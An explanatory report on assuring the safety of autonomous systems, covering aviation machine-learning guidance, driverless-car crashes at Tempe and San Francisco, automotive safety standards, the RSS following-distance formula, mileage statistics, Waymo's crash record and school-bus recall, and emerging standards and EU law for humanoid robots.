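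EASA's guidance on machine learning, a concept paper now in its second issue, covers Levels 1 and 2 of the agency's AI scale. Level 1 consists of applications that enhance human capabilities. A system that advises a pilot fits these levels more easily than a drone that acts on the advice by itself. A research project for EASA examined whether training data are representative, whether a network performs well on new data, and whether it is robust. For ACAS Xu, engineers can cover the whole range of encounters in the table because they can take training examples from anywhere in it, but no such table exists for what a camera might see.

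A detailed industry standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, is still in preparation. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, has worked on it since 2019. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls it the first international standard for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment. The committee opened a draft for comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, gave June 2026 as the publication target. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

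The ACAS Xu networks stop learning before installation and give the same scores whenever the same program runs on the same inputs, so the working group's description of AI as fundamentally non-deterministic does not fit them. Non-determinism is a greater concern for systems that keep learning in use. The group plans a separate report, with a target date of June 2027, on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

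## Driverless cars on public roads

A driverless taxi works at high autonomy, so nobody has to watch the road. A mistake can kill several people, and those around the car are members of the public who have no training and did not choose to be near it. Fleets of these cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles, so researchers can compare their crashes with those of human drivers. No such comparison exists for a dressing robot or a nuclear inspection robot.

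### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving software. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and intervene, so the car was running at partial autonomy. The official account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The article *Blind Spot* adds some details of the last two seconds.

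| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looks down at her phone, which is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 seconds | The software detects the woman and labels her a vehicle, then at other moments an unknown object or a bicyclist |
| 1.5 seconds | The software plans to steer around her, as if she were standing still |
| 1.2 seconds | The software works out that a collision is imminent, at about 40 mph, but does not brake hard |
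| About 1 second | The operator looks up |
| About 0.2 seconds | The car alerts the operator |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator begins to steer, and the car hits the woman at 39 mph |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of where the woman had been and treated her as a new object with no past movement. It therefore did not predict that she would walk into the car's path.

Uber's engineers had also ruled out emergency braking when it could only soften a crash, not prevent it. That choice probably made the crash more severe. If the car had started to brake 0.3 seconds after the software recognised the danger, at 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 22 mph instead of 39. The delay and braking rate are illustrative, but the NTSB also found that the design increased the risk of testing on public roads.

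The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, along with the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's lax oversight. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking without fully replacing it. It filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber's self-driving unit had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan, and that it had cut the crew from two operators to one less than five months before the crash.

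No part of the car had broken, so a search for failed components would have found little. STPA would have suited the problem better because it examines the feedback each controller gets. The design relied on the operator to brake in an emergency, but the car could not detect whether she was watching, and its alert came far too late for her to act.

Model checking could have found the tracking fault. In a model where an object's label can change at any moment, the property "the software keeps an object's past movement when its label changes" fails at the first change. But somebody would have had to think of that property. Simulating pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk would have been an easier way to find the fault. According to Fortune, Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have recognised the woman and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

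### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi also hit her, stopped, and then pulled towards the side of the road with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent concluded that the taxi could not have predicted the first collision. The taxi then failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of its body had hit her, and misjudged its own position. CarExpert reports that it classified the impact as a side collision, so it pulled over. It should have stayed where it was, as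 the correct response to a frontal collision with a pedestrian.

A guide-word analysis would have been a quick way to find this hazard. For the step "pull over after a collision", the guide word "commission" prompts the team to ask what happens if the car pulls over when it should not. In the worst case, someone is under the car. A formal requirement could then be that, after any contact that might involve a person, the car stays still until someone confirms that it is clear to move. A model checker would find the sequence of events that breaks this rule if the model allows for the car misjudging the type of collision.

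The requirement creates a risk, because a car that stops in a traffic lane can cause another crash. Designers therefore want the car to pull over after minor contact. Whether it stops or pulls over depends on how confidently it classifies what it hit, and in this case the classification was wrong.

Cruise's conduct after the crash did more to end its service than the crash itself. The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise later acknowledged that one reason the department gave was the company's failure to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Hazard analysis and proof do not help with such failures. A regulator needs access to the recordings, and a company needs procedures that make its staff hand them over.

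### Faults, limitations and the safety case

Car makers and technology firms use separate standards for components that fail and for designs that work as intended but are not safe enough. Another standard, UL 4600, is used to evaluate whether the whole argument for the car's safety is sound.

| Standard | Edition | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Harm caused by faults in electrical and electronic systems | A short circuit stops the brakes from responding |
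| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | Harm without a fault, from limits of sensing or design and from foreseeable misuse | The software does not expect pedestrians away from crosswalks |
| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | The safety case for the whole autonomous product | The developer has no evidence that test operators keep watching the road |

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles and gives each hazard an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D. Engineers rate severity from 1 to 3, exposure from 1 to 4, and controllability, which is how easily people can avoid the harm, from 1 (easy) to 3 (hard). They then add the three ratings. A total of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

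Suppose a car's main brakes fail at city speed. The harm could be fatal (severity 3), and people drive in cities all the time (exposure 4). If most drivers could still stop with a separate emergency brake, controllability might be 2, which gives ASIL C. Without a driver, engineers have to rate controllability 3 unless another part of the car can take over, and a 3 raises the level to ASIL D. High autonomy therefore affects the required evidence more directly here than in the drone tables. ISO 26262 recommends, but does not highly recommend, formal verification of software units at levels C and D.

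ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality. It divides the situations a car may meet into four groups, according to whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, such as low sun or a person carrying a large box, and change the design or narrow the operational design domain. They also test widely to find hazardous situations that nobody has listed, and can show that fewer of these remain but not that all have been found.

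The software in the Tempe car mostly did what its designers had planned, so ISO 21448 fits that crash better than ISO 26262. The boundary between the two standards is not sharp. If the designers had meant the software to keep each object's history, losing that history would have been a software fault, which ISO 26262 covers. In 2024, ISO added a document on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800.

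UL 4600 lists what the safety case for an autonomous vehicle has to address, including sensing, machine learning, maintenance, human supervision and the response to a crash, whereas general guidance on safety cases explains how to construct the argument. It does not prescribe tests or set a pass mark. An independent assessor checks the safety case. The developer also has to choose indicators that show whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold once the car is in use. For the Tempe operation, one indicator could have been the share of time that operators looked at the road.

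### Proving that a car keeps its distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules written as mathematics. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, published it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Under these rules, a car must not hit the vehicle in front, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must also be careful where its view is blocked, and avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

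For a car following another in the same lane, the smallest safe gap is:

*d* = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *v*𝒻²/(2*B*)

Here *v*ᵣ is the speed of the rear car, *v*𝒻 is the speed of the front car and *ρ* is the rear car's reaction time. The formula allows the rear car to accelerate at up to *a* during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, while the front car brakes at no more than *B*. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

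Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (45 mph), with *ρ* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Travel during the reaction time | 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² | 10.25 |
| Rear car's braking, from 21 metres per second | 21²/(2 × 4) | 55.1 |
| Front car's braking | 20²/(2 × 8) | −25.0 |
| **Required gap** | | **40.4** |

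If the rear car starts with at least this gap and brakes as prescribed as soon as the gap becomes too small, it cannot hit the front car while the assumptions hold. The proof works by induction, like the one for the surgical tool. The gap is safe at the start, and at every later moment either it is still safe or the car is already braking as the rule requires. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to other manoeuvres and show that if every road user follows the rules, the collisions that the rules cover cannot happen.

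The numbers are the most obvious target for criticism. Each row below changes one assumption in the example:

| What is different | Gap needed in metres |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.4 |
| The front car can brake at 10 metres per second squared | 45.4 |
| The front car is travelling at 16 metres per second, but the sensors measure 20 | 49.4 |
| The rear car takes 1 second to react | 56.5 |
| Worn tyres cut the rear car's braking to 3 metres per second squared | 58.8 |
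| The front car hits a lorry and stops at once | 65.4 |

Engineers can choose values cautious enough to cover all these cases, but the gap soon becomes too large for busy traffic. Even 40 metres is a two-second gap, and other drivers may move into it, forcing the rear car to drop back again. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard that grew partly out of this work, lists the assumptions that developers should state about other road users but leaves developers to choose the values.

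Perception errors are harder to handle because the RSS formula needs the correct position and speed of every relevant object. RSS would not have helped the Tempe car while its software treated the woman as stationary. Nobody can specify mathematically what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image.

Other road users may also break the rules. If someone cuts in two metres ahead, the rear car has to brake but may still crash. Under RSS, the rear car is then blameless. That may be useful in court, but it does not make the injuries less severe. A safety case that relies on RSS needs separate evidence about how often others break the rules and how well the car avoids crashes that would be someone else's fault.

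RSS works well as a run-time monitor. Like the drone's monitor, it can override an unverified planner when the car gets too close to another vehicle. It can monitor any planner, including a learned one, and its assumptions are explicit enough for an assessor to challenge.

### How many miles a claim needs

If fatal crashes happen independently at a steady rate of *r* per mile, the chance of none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. A fleet therefore needs to drive about 3/*r* miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below *r*.

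In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation used the US rate for 2013 of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover the required distance, which depends on the chosen benchmark. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a national rate of 1.34 for 2022, which lowers the requirement to about 224 million miles. National rates also include motorways and country roads, where most driverless taxis do little or no driving.

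A car could be much safer than a human driver and still fail this test:

| True rate of fatal crashes | Chance of none in 275 million miles |
|---|---|
| Same as the benchmark | 5% |
| Half the benchmark | 22% |
| One-fifth | 55% |
| One-tenth | 74% |

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is just short of 275 million, but the 275 million figure assumes no fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stationary vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. Waymo's crash comparisons count crashes regardless of fault, so this one would be included. With one fatal crash, the same claim would take about 435 million miles, and with two, about 578 million. Waymo does not publish a comparison of deaths because it says it has not yet driven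 enough miles for a statistically significant one.

The formula also assumes that the car stays the same. Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions, and a new version may behave differently. One release reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025, and Waymo began to replace it on 5 November. The fleet was then driving two million miles a week, so this release covered roughly 14 million miles. Even if no one had died over that distance, it would show only that the release's fatality rate was below about 21 per 100 million miles, or 20 times the human rate.

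### Evidence that needs fewer miles

Developers can use less severe crashes as an early indicator of safety, because these crashes are more common than fatal ones and a fleet needs far fewer miles to show a difference from human drivers. In the areas where Waymo operates, human drivers have crashes involving serious injury or death at about 19 times the national death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and crashes involving any reported injury at about 350 times that rate. However, the ratio between minor and fatal crashes may not be the same for software as for people. For example, a driverless car might avoid nearly all minor collisions but fail to recognise a rare object at full speed.

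Simulation can repeat dangerous situations as often as engineers like. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful for the kinds of crashes people have, but they do not cover new kinds that the software might cause, such as pulling over with someone under the car.

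Engineers can also count some of the evidence from earlier versions. If they judge a new version similar enough to count a quarter of the previous version's 200 million failure-free miles, they start with credit for 50 million and need 225 million more. The result depends heavily on the fraction they choose, and they have to justify it. Comparing the two versions on the same simulated journeys can help.

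Insurers face a similar difficulty when a fleet moves to a new city. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies credibility weighting, a standard insurance method that combines earlier evidence with new experience, much as the dressing robot updates its estimates. But a city with snow or trams may have hazards that are absent from the earlier record, and weighting that record cannot account for them.

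### Waymo's safety case and crash record

The top-level goal of Waymo's safety case is to show an "absence of unreasonable risk". The company divides hazards among the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and its operations, and sets acceptance criteria before it evaluates each new release. A separate safety case covers whether that process is suitable. Waymo uses its crash statistics to check these decisions later, not as the basis for making them. It has published the approach but not the full argument and evidence, so outsiders cannot check whether a given release met the criteria.

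The crash data are more open. Under a standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, operators must report crashes involving automated driving systems. Waymo also publishes its mileage. These are its results up to June 2026:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
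| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals are based on the number of crashes and treat the human benchmark as exact, so the real uncertainty is greater. The first row compares about three Waymo crashes with the 58 that the benchmark predicts.

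Kusano and colleagues published the newest peer-reviewed comparison that Waymo cites, in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025). It covers 56.7 million miles and uses the same methods. They found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death (95% confidence interval: 39% to 99%). The newer figures fall inside that range and narrow it considerably.

The reductions vary by type of crash. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had been in 15 crashes between vehicles at intersections in which an injury was reported, compared with the benchmark's prediction of 404. For rear-end crashes, the figures were 88 and 169. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that in more severe rear-end crashes between 2021 and 2024, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they ran into the vehicle in front. This probably explains the smaller reduction, because better software in the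 front car can do little to stop a human driver from running into it.

### How far to trust the comparison

Waymo's benchmark covers all human drivers in the same counties, weighted towards the areas where its cars drive most. It leaves out freeways and does not adjust for the time of day. The cities in the data have little snow, so the results do not cover driving in snow.

The benchmark for injuries also includes the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56 per million miles, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The adjustment therefore has a fairly small effect on the result, and the choice of city has a bigger one. Waymo's injury rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67) and Los Angeles (0.86), but the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, so the reductions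 are 90% and 65%.

Jang found that about 52% of driverless crashes in the federal data involved an unoccupied car, which has nobody inside to injure. Among crashes severe enough to compare, someone was hurt in 28% of those with a driverless car and 66% of those with a human driver. The share was 44% for driverless cars with people on board, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Jang compares only the outcomes of crashes, not how often they occur. Waymo replies that it also counts injuries to people outside the car, and that airbags open whether or not anyone is inside. The similar reduction in airbag crashes supports Waymo on this point.

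*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) is an outside check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund. Its researchers removed duplicate reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had. The rate was 76% lower than for human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, although the sample there was small.

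The comparison depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes to count, and they classed only 22% of the 736 they considered as reportable. But people fail to report about half of all crashes, which would tend to make human drivers look safer than they are. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because those companies do not publish their driverless mileage.

Insurance data give similar results. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* describes a study of 25.3 million miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than among drivers in general. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with drivers of recent car models. Insurers judge claims for their own purposes, so this comparison does not depend on police reports, although Waymo collaborated on the study.

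Together, these results are good evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes than the average driver on the same streets. They are much weaker evidence about deaths, freeways, new software releases or other companies' cars.

### Faults that appeared only in use

US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, attributes this to a software feature that moved the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, so it could now classify the car as blocking the bus it had stopped for and make it drive on.

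| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | The new release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | First known case |
| October | Engineers notice more cases and find the cause |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs a correction in all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 cars |

Waymo knew of no collisions from this fault, so it did not affect any of the crash rates above. The feature had been harmless until a change elsewhere in the software activated the conflict. Model checking could have found the conflict earlier. The specification would require a car stopped for a school bus to stay stopped until the signals go off. A checker that covered every possible prediction about the bus would have found the case in which the "do not block" rule overrides this requirement, even before the August release made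 the triggering prediction common.

Incidents continued after the correction. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up pupils and asked a remote assistant whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant answered "No", according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. A proof about the car's rules would not have helped here, because the car acted on false information from a person. STPA would include the assistant in the control structure and examine what happens when the answer is wrong.

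On 9 November 2026, NHTSA said it had opened a review of the recall, covering 2,895 cars. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the incidents occurred after the date Waymo gave for finishing the correction. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is limited evidence that the correction worked, because schools close for the summer and not every bus has a camera.

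A separate investigation concerns a child whom a Waymo hit near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. She ran out from between stopped vehicles and had minor injuries. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. That comparison starts with the car already at 17 mph, but a careful driver might have been going more slowly before the child appeared, as the RSS rule about blocked views suggests. NHTSA is also asking how the car should behave near a school at drop-off time.

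### The law in late 2026

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, lets countries approve cars that keep their lane on motorways without constant supervision. The driver must still take over when the car signals, so these cars have conditional autonomy. In January 2026, a UN working party agreed a draft regulation for automated driving in general and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote scheduled for June. The draft would require a safety management system, a safety case, tests and monitoring in use. UN regulations enter into force at least six months after adoption, so this one could not take effect before the end of 2026 even if adopted in June.

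The United States does not require federal approval before a driverless car goes on the road. Manufacturers themselves certify that each vehicle meets federal safety standards, which cover things like brakes and crash protection but not driving decisions. A vehicle that does not meet a standard because it has no steering wheel or pedals may need an exemption, which normally covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. In 2025 the Department of Transportation announced a framework meant to remove barriers to automated vehicles. It also plans to revise standards that assume a human driver. States such as California issue their own permits. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can investigate and seek a recall, but usually only after a fault has appeared in use.

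After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require developers to submit safety self-assessments, which were voluntary at the time, and that it evaluate the submissions. In January 2025, NHTSA proposed a programme that would include independent assessment of developers' safety processes, but the programme would also be voluntary.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does require authorisation. A company becomes responsible for how an authorised car drives, and a person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. The government planned to allow small passenger services from spring 2026 and to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so authorisation under that system is not yet available.

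The Act also requires the government to write safety principles that aim for cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Waymo's benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, because nobody has reliable figures for the miles that careful drivers cover. A car could therefore be in far fewer crashes than the average driver and still fall short of the British standard.

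## Humanoid robots that run on learned models

A humanoid robot has arms, a torso and usually two legs, and its makers want people to give it open-ended jobs in ordinary words. Nobody yet has a settled way to show that such a robot is safe. China alone made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). Some humanoids already work in factories, including Agility Robotics' machines, which operate inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts plant. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* reports that some companies also plan to put humanoids in homes.

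### From camera images to movement

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on pictures and text from the web, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. RT-2, which Google published in 2023, treats movement as a kind of text. It divides the range of each part of a movement, such as how far the hand goes left or right, into 256 steps and outputs a number for each part. If the hand could move up to 10 centimetres either way, each step would be about 0.8 millimetres. The robot makes the movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats.

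A language-model planner turns an instruction into a list of steps or a short program, which ordinary controllers carry out. An engineer or another program can check this plan before the robot moves, but a vision-language-action model may go straight from images to movement without producing a plan.

Most methods in the earlier cases depend on a known set of tasks. The integrator of a factory arm measures its stopping time with the heaviest planned part, and a guide-word team works through a flowchart. Neither is possible for a robot that accepts any request. With 20 actions, 200 household objects and 10 places to put them, a team would have to consider 40,000 combinations, and more if it took into account who else was in the room.

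Model checking also needs decision rules that engineers can read, such as the nuclear robot's plans. A vision-language-action model can have billions of parameters and no written plans. Solvers for neural networks do not solve this problem, because they need a mathematical definition of what to check, and nobody can define mathematically which camera images contain a child.

Testing supports claims only about the version tested. Retraining can change how the robot performs every task, including tasks that the new data did not cover. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2023) warns that if a model keeps learning in use, its behaviour moves steadily away from what engineers tested. Two robots with the same software may also behave differently. Gao Jiyang, founder of the robot maker Galaxea, said that a large model can amplify subtle mechanical differences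 between units, according to ECNS's *Humanoid robotics making big strides* (2026). Good performance by one robot is therefore weaker evidence about how another will perform.

### When cutting the power makes the robot fall

A controller can make an ordinary robot arm safe by cutting the power, because the brakes then hold the arm still. A humanoid has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright, so cutting its power makes it fall. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* explains that this can be more dangerous than whatever caused the stop. Some humanoids weigh nearly 200 pounds (90 kilograms), and Michele Silva, of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore, told Mint that one could "fall over and crush you".

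Suppose a robot 1.8 metres tall falls like a rigid pole. Its head hits the floor at √(3 × 9.8 × 1.8), or about 7.3 metres per second (16 mph), and the robot can strike anyone within 1.8 metres. In the factory example, the protective separation distance was 1.19 metres. At that distance, a stop that protects a worker from a robot arm could make a humanoid fall on them. Real robots bend as they fall, so the speed may be lower, but where they land is harder to predict.

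A humanoid therefore needs a way to stop with its power on, perhaps by standing still, kneeling or folding up. The German company Neura Robotics makes a 176-pound humanoid called 4NE1. The company's founder told Mint that the robot tries to recover its balance if a knee joint stops responding, and collapses onto itself if it can't. Both responses need working motors, sensors and software just after something has failed.

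Balance then becomes a safety function and needs an integrity level. A robot that fell unexpectedly once in 1,000 hours would have 1,000 times the highest failure rate that PL d allows for this function. Developers often train the balance controller too, in which case a learned component performs the safety function. IEEE (2025) calls stability the critical bottleneck for humanoid standards and the area most urgently in need of performance measures and ways to validate safety.

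### Incidents so far

Humanoid makers told Mint that they knew of no deaths or serious injuries caused by these robots. This is only mildly reassuring, because the claim comes from the makers and doesn't include how many hours the robots have spent near people.

Videos show several minor incidents. A humanoid danced uncontrollably in a restaurant, and another kicked a small child during a performance in China. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that in September 2026 a humanoid kicked its developer during a demonstration in China and knocked the remote control out of his hand. He was unhurt. If the only stop button was on that remote, the kick also left him unable to stop the robot.

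In an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, a customer pushed a humanoid, which then moved towards him and made kicking movements until staff intervened. According to Adevărul, the movements could have come from the robot's programming, its contact sensors or a remote operator. None of these accounts establishes that a learned model was in control, but they show that people in public places get close enough to humanoids to be kicked, with no fence or training to protect them.

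### Standards for robots that balance

Existing standards leave a gap for balancing robots that move around industrial sites. According to a proposal that the UK trade association MTA circulated in 2025, ISO 3691-4, for driverless trucks, excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial sites. In May 2025, ISO approved a project to fill this gap. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and aim to publish the standard around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*.

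The new standard, ISO 25785-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*), had reached the committee draft stage by June 2026, in which committee members comment on the text. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, including humanoids, four-legged robots and wheeled balancing robots. The scope extends beyond humanoids because experts could not easily agree on what counts as one.

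ISO 25785-1 covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it does not apply to homes. It also leaves out robots steered entirely by remote control and hazards from loads such as molten metal or acid. Part 2 will cover whole applications, the same division used in the standards for factory arms. Novanta, a sensor and motion-control company that takes part in the drafting, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that the group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to reach them. This leaves room for new designs, but assessors will need a test for each outcome, and it is hard to write one that shows a robot will not fall on people.

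Humanoids in homes come under ISO 13482, which ISO is revising. The technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee told IEEE Spectrum (2026) that the revision addresses hazard identification and risk assessment but sets no limits and proposes no test methods.

China is developing standards faster and for more topics. Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026) reports that a committee under the industry ministry released a six-part national framework in February 2026, with one part covering safety and ethics throughout a robot's life. The framework is a plan for standards and does not itself set safety requirements. In August the ministry proposed writing at least 100 key standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). By late October the State Administration for Market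 Regulation had approved six national standards for humanoids, including one on how they perceive their surroundings, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026).

In December the ministry announced plans for nine mandatory standards. ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026) reports that they include electrical and mechanical safety and may take 18 months to draft. They would then be ready in mid-2028, about when ISO expects to publish. An official expects China to make over 100,000 humanoids in 2026 alone, so many robots will be in use before either set of rules is ready.

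China's science ministry also issued ethical guidelines that ask developers to let people suspend or end a robot's operations when necessary, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026). A balancing robot can fall if its power is cut, so developers need to provide more than a power switch.

### Sorting AI by its role in safety

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 helps engineers decide what evidence a learned component needs. It places the component on two scales, including a usage level that depends on the component's role in relation to a safety function.

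| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on a humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system, where it can make decisions automatically | A camera network detects a person and triggers the stop |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system but cannot make its decisions | A network checks the stop's sensors for wear |
| B1 | Helps engineers develop a safety function that can decide automatically | A tool generates the logic for the stop |
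| B2 | Helps engineers develop the safety system, with no automated decisions | A tool suggests test cases |
| C | Stays outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A task model determines how often the robot approaches people |
| D | Stays outside and cannot affect the safety function, because engineers have separated them | A speech model on its own computer makes small talk |

The other scale is the technology class, which depends on how well engineers can assure the technology. Existing safety standards are enough to develop and review Class I technology. They are only partly enough for Class II, and engineers cannot use them for Class III, as *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) explains.

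Engineers can use the two scales together to choose methods. A Class I component can follow the existing standards whatever its role. At level D, the class matters little because engineers can verify the separate safety function in the usual way. The hydrogen paper uses this option for a learned model that warns operators about gas leaks, while an independent, conventional system handles emergency shutdown. Designers can even update the learned model during use. Class III at level A1 is the hardest combination, and designers need either to find new kinds of evidence or to move the learned component out of the safety function.

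A humanoid's task model changes how often a safety system has to act, which is ISO/IEC's own example of a level C AI technique. This applies even if a separate system can stop the robot, which may make the model look like a level D component. In the nuclear example, the stop was needed once in 20 years, so it could fail once in 500 demands, which meant SIL 2. If the stop were needed once in two years with a new version of the model, it could fail only once in 5,000 demands, which means SIL 3. A software update could therefore make an unchanged stop inadequate, so engineers need to track how often the stop acts.

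The balance controller is harder to place outside the safety function. If the robot must stay upright to be safe, the controller belongs at level A1, so a learned one must meet the strictest evidence requirements.

TR 5469 gives qualitative guidance on relative risk but does not set pass/fail thresholds. Its successor, the technical specification TS 22440, is still in draft. Committee voting on the third part, which contains worked examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC page for *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

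### EU law from January 2027

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety components that perform safety functions and whose behaviour is fully or partly "self-evolving" through machine learning. If a manufacturer builds such a system into its own machine, the outside body must assess that system but not the rest of the machine.

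If a humanoid uses a self-evolving camera network to detect people and stop, the manufacturer needs an outside assessment because the network performs a safety function. If a conventional laser scanner triggers the stop and a learned model only plans the tasks, this requirement does not apply to the planner. Like TR 5469, the law therefore gives manufacturers a reason to keep learned components out of safety functions. It is less clear how the requirement applies to a network that stops learning before sale, or to a learned balance controller.

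Under a related test, the EU's AI Act treats an AI safety component as high-risk if its product needs third-party assessment under listed EU product laws. Amendments in 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk AI in such products until 2 August 2028. A humanoid with a self-evolving person detector will therefore need assessment under the Machinery Regulation about a year and a half before those duties begin.

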